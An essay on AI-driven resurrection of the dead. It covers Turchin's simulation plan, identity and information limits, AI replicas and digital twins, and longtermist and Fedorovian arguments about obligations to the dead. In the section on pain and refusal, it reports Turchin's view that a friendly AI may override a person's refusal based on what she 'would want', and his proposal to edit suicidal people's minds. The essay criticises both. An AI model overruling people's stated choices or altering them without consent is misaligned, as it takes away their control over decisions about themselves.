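In Turchin's plan, a future artificial intelligence (AI) first collects every surviving trace of the past: writing, photographs, video, brain scans where they exist, and DNA from graves, old furniture or even soil. It then simulates human history from a date when the records are good enough, perhaps as early as the invention of writing or as late as the early twentieth century. It steers the simulation towards certain outcomes known in advance, so Homer, for instance, must write the *Iliad*. People who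 left almost no trace appear as background characters without minds of their own, or the AI makes them up at random.

Whenever someone in the simulation dies, the AI records the state of that person's mind. By the end it has approximate models of most people who ever lived, as they were at death. It moves them into a second simulation, an afterlife that at first resembles whatever their religion promised, and gradually teaches them where they really are. (Turchin would have the AI skip unbearable suffering along the way.)

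He has a good reason for simulating everyone at once. To simulate a single life, the AI would have to simulate the hundreds of other people involved in it. It can also use one piece of evidence to simulate many minds, since if a town had a tower, for example, everyone who lived there knew about it.

The weak step is steering the simulation toward the person who actually lived. Turchin expects a person's DNA, put through the same upbringing and corrected against known facts, to produce a mind very close to the original. But identical twins share their DNA and much of their upbringing, and they still have different memories. In *Resurrection through simulation*, an earlier outline of the idea, Cannell (2012) considers the related objection that nobody can predict even the weather more than a few weeks ahead. He replies that the AI would be filling in a past that it partly knows, which is easier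 than forecasting. This is true, but it only gives the AI a likely past, such as a believable storm for some afternoon in 1350 that may not be the storm that happened.

Cannell accepts this but argues that a roughly accurate ancestor is still better than an invented person, and that greater accuracy is better. That follows if identity comes in degrees, as Ettinger thought, but it would not have satisfied Fedorov.

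### Would it be the same person?

Even a perfect reconstruction faces Bulgakov's objection that a copy of the dead man is not the dead man. Turchin answers that a copy is the same person as the original if it could not discover from its own inner experience which one it is, even if it could somehow compare the two. He thinks some view of this kind is probably right if there are no souls. His view is a version of the pattern view of identity, on which a person is a pattern of mental organisation.

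Turchin's test helps only if identity involves nothing beyond what a person could discover by introspection, and Bulgakov denied that. The test also can't rule out two fathers, because the AI could run the finished program twice and both men would pass. Some philosophers, following Derek Parfit, reply that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not strict identity. That view could comfort a man about to die, but it is less useful to a son who wants to know whether he has repaid his father.

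Turchin and Chernyakov concede much of this. They separate how similar two minds are, which people could measure, from whether an exact copy of a person would be that person, which nobody can currently answer. They advise preserving as much as possible, in case something other than information turns out to matter.

One reply to Cannell raises a different worry, that a mind might need the right causes as well as the right pattern. If a person is destroyed and an unrelated process happens to produce the same pattern, it is not obvious that the person has survived. A reconstruction from traces does have a causal link to the dead woman, because she wrote the letters and the letters shaped the model. But that link covers only what the letters and other traces determine. Any details the AI guesses have no such link to her, even if the guesses are right.

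### How much is missing

One informal estimate, from an online discussion of resurrection, is that about 10¹¹ bits would specify a human mind closely enough that the remaining errors were no bigger than its ordinary day-to-day changes. Nobody knows the true figure, so the following calculation of how much the AI would have to guess is only an illustration.

Suppose a woman left her complete genome and ten million words of writing, about a hundred long novels. Human genomes are so alike that her differences from a standard one would fit into roughly four megabytes, or 3 × 10⁷ bits. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per letter, so her writing would add perhaps 6 × 10⁷ bits, for a total of about 10⁸. Even if every bit revealed something new about her mind, 99.9 per cent of the 10¹¹ bits would remain unknown.

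Each unknown bit doubles the number of minds that fit the evidence. Using her genome and books reduces the number of candidates from one with about 30.10 billion digits to one with about 30.07 billion. If Bostrom's planet-sized computer had checked one candidate per operation since the Big Bang, the number of candidates checked would have only sixty digits.

A faster computer wouldn't solve the problem, because all the remaining candidates fit the evidence equally well. Turchin's examples of facts that may be lost are whether Tsar Alexander I took part in the plot to kill his father and whether a certain girl had a crush on you.

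The illustration probably exaggerates the gap. Much of any mind is common to all people or predictable from the person's time and place. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that people retain about 10⁹ bits over a lifetime. By that estimate, the woman's traces would supply a tenth of what the AI needs, but the number of candidates would still have about 270 million digits. People who record their whole lives on video will leave far more than 10¹¹ bits, though most of that data will show rooms and streets. A medieval peasant left no writing and possibly no DNA.

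### Smith, Simpson and the parallel universes

Tipler proposed making every possible mind, but that would not identify the one you want. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library containing every possible book, and finding a particular lost book in it would take as much information as writing the book out. Similarly, picking the right person from all the possible minds would take exactly the information that was missing.

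The philosopher Paul Almond suggested in 2006 that a computer could avoid having to pick a mind by filling an empty mind file with random ones and zeros taken from quantum events. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome occurs in some branch of reality, so every dead person would wake up in at least one branch. Turchin objects that most of the results would be gibberish or damaged minds, and that any particular person would wake in only a vanishingly small share of branches, which he calls the person's "measure".

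He therefore proposes using randomness only to fill the gaps. In his example, Bob's friend John has died, and Bob can't remember whether John's surname was Smith or Simpson. The surname stands for everything about John that nobody can recover. Bob rebuilds the rest of John and chooses the surname by tossing a quantum coin. If John was really Smith, Smith returns in only half the branches, so his measure falls from 1 to ½.

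The thought experiment also includes a second universe, identical except that the dead friend there was Simpson. Its Bob has the same gap in his memory and also tosses a coin. Smith and Simpson each return in half the branches of each universe, and ½ + ½ = 1, so neither man has lost any measure, although the two Bobs can never communicate. Turchin describes this as an acausal trade, in which each Bob creates whichever man the coin selects and treats him well because he expects his counterpart to do the same.

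The sum works only if there is a multiverse of the right kind, the other Bobs also do their part, and the coin's odds match how common each John is. If universes with a dead Smith were twice as common as universes with a dead Simpson, a fair coin would bring back too few Smiths. Turchin partly deals with this by randomizing John's simulated life instead of his finished mind, so that the name and its consequences at least fit together.

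Even if all this holds, half the Bobs who lost Smith get Simpson instead. With billions of missing bits rather than one, Bob will almost never meet the friend he lost. In Fedorov's terms, each son resurrects a stranger's father and trusts someone in another universe to resurrect his own. The causal objection is also strongest here, because nothing about the dead Smith reached the universe where the other Bob's coin produced Smith's name.

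### AI replicas of the dead

People can already make replicas of the dead from their messages, recordings and photographs, without simulating history or modelling a brain. A relative or a company gives the person's text to a language model, either as background for each conversation or as further training, so that it replies in the person's style. Other software clones the voice from recordings and animates a photograph. Turchin and Chernyakov class such chatbots as partial resurrection, which reconstructs behaviour without the inner states behind it.

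In May 2025, the family of Christopher Pelkey, an army veteran killed in a road-rage shooting in 2021, played a video at his killer's sentencing in Arizona in which a replica of Pelkey forgave the man. His sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the words, which she said didn't necessarily express her own view but were what her brother would have thought. The judge said he felt the forgiveness was genuine. Wales may have known her brother well enough to be right, but if so, that knowledge came from her, and the software supplied only a face and a voice.

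In 2025 Olivier Toubia and colleagues at Columbia University published the answers of more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions. They used these to build a "digital twin" of each person, a language model supplied with that person's answers. The twins scored about 72 per cent for accuracy on questions the researchers had held back. The people themselves scored about 82 per cent when they answered the same questions again, so the twins seem to come close to matching people's own consistency.

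A larger test by the same group, also from 2025, suggests that this kind of score is easy to misread. Across nineteen new studies, the twins were about 75 per cent accurate, but so were generic characters built only from details such as age and sex. Most of the accuracy evidently came from what similar people have in common. The correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they were modelled on, which measures how well the twins captured differences between individuals, was only about 0.2, where 1 is perfect. Personal data improved the correlation, so the twins had captured a little of what distinguished each person.

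Toubia's group built these twins from a few hours of questionnaires, and richer records may produce much better twins. Better prediction still wouldn't settle whether anyone had come back, since a wife can often predict her husband's answers without being him. The group could find the twins' mistakes only because the people they modeled were alive to give their own answers. A dead man's family can compare a replica only with what they remember of him, so it may satisfy them completely while being wrong about things he never told them.

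## The claims of the dead and the claims of future people

Even if engineers solved every technical problem described so far and could bring back the dead as themselves, someone would still have to provide the resources, and people not yet born might lose the most.

Longtermists put these future people at the centre of ethics. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, define longtermism as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, go further, arguing that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. In *Summary*, a short guide to their paper, Thornley separates the claim about which actions have the most value from the claim about what people ought to do. So someone could think that resurrection would produce less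 value than other projects and still think that the living owe it to the dead.

The longtermist argument starts from the number of people who may live in the future. Recorded history goes back 5,000 years, but if humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, it has over 200,000 years left. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, report Greaves and MacAskill's estimates that at least 10¹⁴ people are still to come if humanity stays on Earth, and 10¹⁸ to 10⁴⁵ if it doesn't. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, add the moral premise that an event's importance does not depend on when it happens.

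Fedorov could have accepted the longtermist premise that future happiness counts. Longtermists leave out the dead because they see nothing that anyone can do for them. If resurrection were possible, that reason would no longer hold. A revived Roman's happiness would lie in the future, so longtermists would have to count it like anyone else's.

### One task for everyone

Jonathan Ratcliffe, a scholar of Mongolian epic, compares Fedorov with William MacAskill in The Latecomer's *Uncommon Tasks*. Both think that human effort can avert catastrophe, and both want people to settle space. Fedorov wanted room for the resurrected, while MacAskill wants more happy people and writes that a civilisation "twice as long or twice as large is twice as good".

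They also disagree about how quickly to act. MacAskill worries about value lock-in, an event after which one set of values persists for an extremely long time. He puts the chance of lock-in eventually happening above 80 per cent, and the chance of it happening this century above 10 per cent. He would like humanity to spend centuries working out what is right before it does anything irreversible, such as spreading across the stars, whereas Fedorov thought he already knew. Ratcliffe suggests that MacAskill might regard the Common Task as something to avoid locking in, partly because an elite that became immortal could hold power for ever.

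This is Ratcliffe's inference, not MacAskill's claim, but it fits Fedorov's plan well. The plan requires everyone to take part. Once the task is complete, nobody dies or is born, so no new generation grows up to question the arrangement.

On the other hand, the resurrected would bring back every moral code that people have ever held. That might not reassure MacAskill either. He credits the Quakers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries with much of the campaign against slavery, and most of the people who have ever lived died before that campaign began. If they all came back and voted, they might not keep abolition. Still, much of the danger comes from the compulsion and the autocrat in Fedorov's plan, and a voluntary project could do without both.

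### Why not make new people?

Turchin reports a common objection to his own plan. Reviving the dead would use vast resources and produce people badly adapted to the world they woke up in, so anyone who wants more happiness should create new, healthy people instead.

The demographers Toshiko Kaneda and Carl Haub estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born, about fourteen times the number alive today. Even the lowest estimate of the future population, 10¹⁴, would mean about 850 future people for every person born so far.

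That looks hopeless for the dead, but their relatively small number also makes them easy to accommodate. If each of the 117 billion got one more lifetime, they would use only about a tenth of one per cent of the lifetimes in that lowest estimate. Fedorov wanted them to live for ever, though. After about 85,000 years each, they would have used as many years of life as 10¹⁴ people who each lived a century.

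The choice between reviving the dead and creating new people depends on how much good the same resources would do in each case, not on the size of the future. Suppose a revived medieval peasant and a new person would be equally happy, but reviving the peasant takes twice the resources, since somebody has to reconstruct his mind and then teach him to live in a strange world. If only total welfare counts, it is better to create new people, because the same resources would produce twice as much happiness. This would be true even if the whole future contained only a few thousand people. If both took the same resources, it would make no difference which of them came to life.

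Now suppose that a benefit counts three times as much when it goes to someone who has already existed. Reviving the peasant then counts for three times as much but takes only twice the resources, so it is the better choice. In general, the extra weight has to be greater than the extra resources required. A plausible reason for the extra weight is that the peasant lost something when he died, whereas someone who never exists loses nothing.

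According to *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'* (Southan, 2022), it is controversial whether adding happy people is good in itself, but Greaves and MacAskill think longtermists don't have to believe it is, because people today can also improve the lives of those who will exist anyway. A longtermist without that belief could still oppose resurrection, since 117 billion resurrected people would compete for resources with the people who will exist anyway.

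The extra weight also depends on getting the right person back. In the discussion that followed *Resurrection through simulation*, one reader pointed out that whoever runs the computer is choosing between two kinds of new mind, one of them modelled on an old mind. If the revived peasant is only a copy, the man who died gets nothing. If there is a one in ten chance that he is the same man, his benefits count for three with probability 0.1 and for one with probability 0.9, an average of 1.2, so he is no longer worth twice the price. Bulgakov's doubt about copies therefore matters even to people who think he was probably wrong.

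Cannell replied that he would rather live in a future with his grandparents than one with somebody's better designs. Most people would probably agree about their own grandparents. But each person would have this preference for only a handful of people, and Cannell expected many of the others to come "along for the ride".

### Can the dead collect a debt?

Fedorov would have rejected this arithmetic. Someone who owes a neighbour a hundred pounds can't settle the debt by giving the money to a stranger who would enjoy it more. If the living owe their ancestors life, they still owe it even when there are 850 other possible beneficiaries.

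But people should meet their obligations with their own resources, and resurrection might use up what later generations need. It is also unclear who has the obligation. If the technology takes centuries to arrive, everyone now alive will be dead, and people who don't exist yet will have to decide whether they owe us anything. One reader of Cannell's post thought they would rescue us so that they could expect later generations to rescue them. That might work as a custom, but nothing would force later generations to follow it, and people who had stopped dying would not need it.

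Turchin answers the call to create new people instead of resurrecting the dead by pointing out that societies care for the terminally ill, although it would be much cheaper to pay surrogate mothers to bear healthy children. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only total welfare matters, because hardly anyone would abandon the sick to create more people. It is a weaker argument for resurrection, because a sick person would suffer if her doctors abandoned her, whereas the dead are not aware of waiting.

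A defender of resurrection can try to close that gap in stages. Doctors should revive a girl whose heart has just stopped. If she had been frozen for a century and they could still revive her, they should do that too. The defender can then ask why they shouldn't also revive a girl who died in 1930 and left only bones. The passage of time alone is a poor reason to refuse. But someone would have to guess most of that girl's mind, and the person who woke up might not be her.

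Resurrecting the dead can wait, so it doesn't compete with the most urgent longtermist cause, preventing human extinction. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to resurrect them. Preserving evidence about the dead can't wait, and Turchin recommends doing it now, in archives and museums. This costs little and would be useful to historians even if nobody is ever resurrected.

Turchin's chain of obligation runs from each revived person to her own dead relatives. It doesn't weaken as it goes further back in time, since a Bronze Age woman would miss her mother as much as anyone does. But someone who denies owing resurrection to her own parents never starts the chain. Someone who revives a single friend out of love takes on, at most, a duty not to leave that friend lonely, and a few thousand companions from the same period might be enough to meet it.

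Fedorov's version of the chain, which runs from children to parents, also leaves out many people. For most of history, about half of all children died before they were fifteen, and they had no descendants to owe them life. Turchin's version can include them because it allows other relatives. A revived mother would surely want her dead children back, but out of love rather than debt. A child who lived for three days left almost no memories to restore, and it is hard to say how reviving him would differ from making a new baby with the same genes.

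The chain does not stop at human beings either. The earliest humans had parents, who had parents, and no mother belonged to a different species from her child. Turchin accepts that the argument may extend to animals. Fedorov would have had to say which ancestor was the first to count as one of the fathers to be resurrected.

### Pain, refusal and the wicked

In Turchin's plan, the AI recovers people's minds by simulating their lives, so they may have to live through everything again, including their deaths. Doing this for all 117 billion people who have ever lived could add as much misery as human history has contained so far.

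Turchin proposes that the AI switch off experience whenever pain passes some threshold and estimate what the pain would have done to the person. He acknowledges that if the AI can work out the effects of an experience without running it, it may not need the simulation at all. If it can't, the more it skips, the less the result will resemble the original. Turchin's example is a man who has toothache all night and must decide in the morning whether to pay for an implant. The AI can make him suffer the night and see what he decides, or spare him and pick a decision at random. Turchin would accept some loss of accuracy, but he suggests a threshold around the pain of burning to death, so the simulation would still include nearly all the pain that most people ever feel.

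Cannell argues that very few people would prefer nonexistence to the suffering in their lives, and that a long and joyful afterlife would outweigh a finite amount of pain. That may be right for people who would accept the pain in exchange for the afterlife, but nobody can ask them before running the simulation. Another reader suggested that replaying past suffering adds nothing bad to the world, because it has already happened. By that reasoning, it would be harmless to replay a torture a million times. The AI also has to guess much of the past, so it would create some suffering that never happened before.

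Turchin would let people refuse resurrection, and would put a character without a mind in their place wherever they appear in other people's lives. But he argues that someone who refuses because she fears a hostile AI is making a mistake, because if only friendly AIs respect her refusal, any copies of her will be in the hands of hostile ones. He concludes that a friendly AI should probably follow what she would want if she understood this. That would let the AI overrule anyone it considered misinformed, and speculation about other AIs is a weak reason to give it that much power.

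Most of the dead left no instructions about whether they wanted to be resurrected. Reviving them to ask would be fair only if they were then free to die again, just as paramedics treat an unconscious patient who may later refuse further care. Fedorov could not allow that freedom, because his task remains unfinished while anyone is dead.

People who killed themselves are a harder case. Turchin expects that a future society could solve most of the problems that drove them to it, such as humiliation or unbearable pain. In extreme cases he would split the person in two, one who wants to live and one who doesn't, and turn the second one off. Opponents of this kind of editing compare it to reviving a woman unchanged except that she now loves the dictator. It would be better to revive people who killed themselves as they were and offer them treatment they can refuse. They would wake in the despair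 they had died to escape, but they would decide what happened next.

Fedorov never explained what to do with the wicked. Ratcliffe imagines Pol Pot and the medieval child murderer Gilles de Rais coming back alongside one's grandmother, and wonders whether Fedorov hoped they would be grateful enough to reform. Ratcliffe compares this idea with the belief of a few early Christian thinkers, notably Origen and Gregory of Nyssa, that God will eventually save everyone, though the worst sinners will take a very long time to atone. A commenter on Cannell's post preferred to "repair" such people after their simulated lives ended. If that means changing them without their consent, it raises the same problem as editing suicidal people.

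Resurrection would bring back murder victims as well as their murderers, so a murder would no longer be a permanent loss. The murderers could live on other planets, far from everyone they had hurt. Most victims would probably accept that, but Fedorov wanted humanity to be a single family and would have considered this separation a failure.

### Whose cosmism?

Some critics of Silicon Valley group cosmism with longtermism. The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published by Truthdig, Torres argues that these overlapping movements explain why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute,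 DAIR, traces the values behind that race to Anglo-American eugenics.

The C in TESCREAL stands for modern cosmism, not Fedorov's. Torres explains the term through a manifesto by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and dates the bundle from the late 1980s, more than eighty years after Fedorov died. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises Gebru and Torres's academic paper and lists the C as "(modern) Cosmism". Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, also based on the paper, dates this cosmism to Goertzel's 2010 manifesto.

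Goertzel (2010), in *What Is Cosmism?*, mentions the Russian cosmists, names Tsiolkovsky as the most famous of them, and says he is "largely ignoring the particulars" of earlier uses of the word "cosmism". He does share Fedorov's hope of resurrection. His manifesto opens with ten convictions, and the sixth includes a prediction that people will eventually resurrect the dead by "copying them to the future". Goertzel took the list mostly from Giulio Prisco, whom the Russian cosmists influenced, so Fedorov may have influenced it indirectly. But the ten convictions are about what people will be able to do, and none of them includes Fedorov's main argument, that the living owe something to the dead.

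In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan objects to the whole grouping, arguing that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these views as if they held them all, when many effective altruists, for instance, worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan grants that the label can help outsiders see what people in Silicon Valley take for granted even when they disagree about AI. Brennan also considers cosmism a near-synonym of extropianism, an early form of organised transhumanism.

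They also disagree about whether longtermists would sacrifice people alive today. Torres thinks their theory implies that they would, since trillions of future lives would outweigh the present population. Brennan replies that the large effective altruist funders support both present and future people, and that anyone who worries about climate change already cares about people who don't exist yet. This is a fair defence of what longtermists do, but Torres also objects to what their theory would permit.

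Fedorov doesn't fit well on either side of this argument. The charge of eugenics would fit Tsiolkovsky, but not Fedorov, who wanted to resurrect everyone. He would also have objected to the view, which Torres attributes to longtermists, that the most tragic thing about extinction is that trillions of people would never be born. Fedorov grieved for the dead and wanted births to stop eventually.
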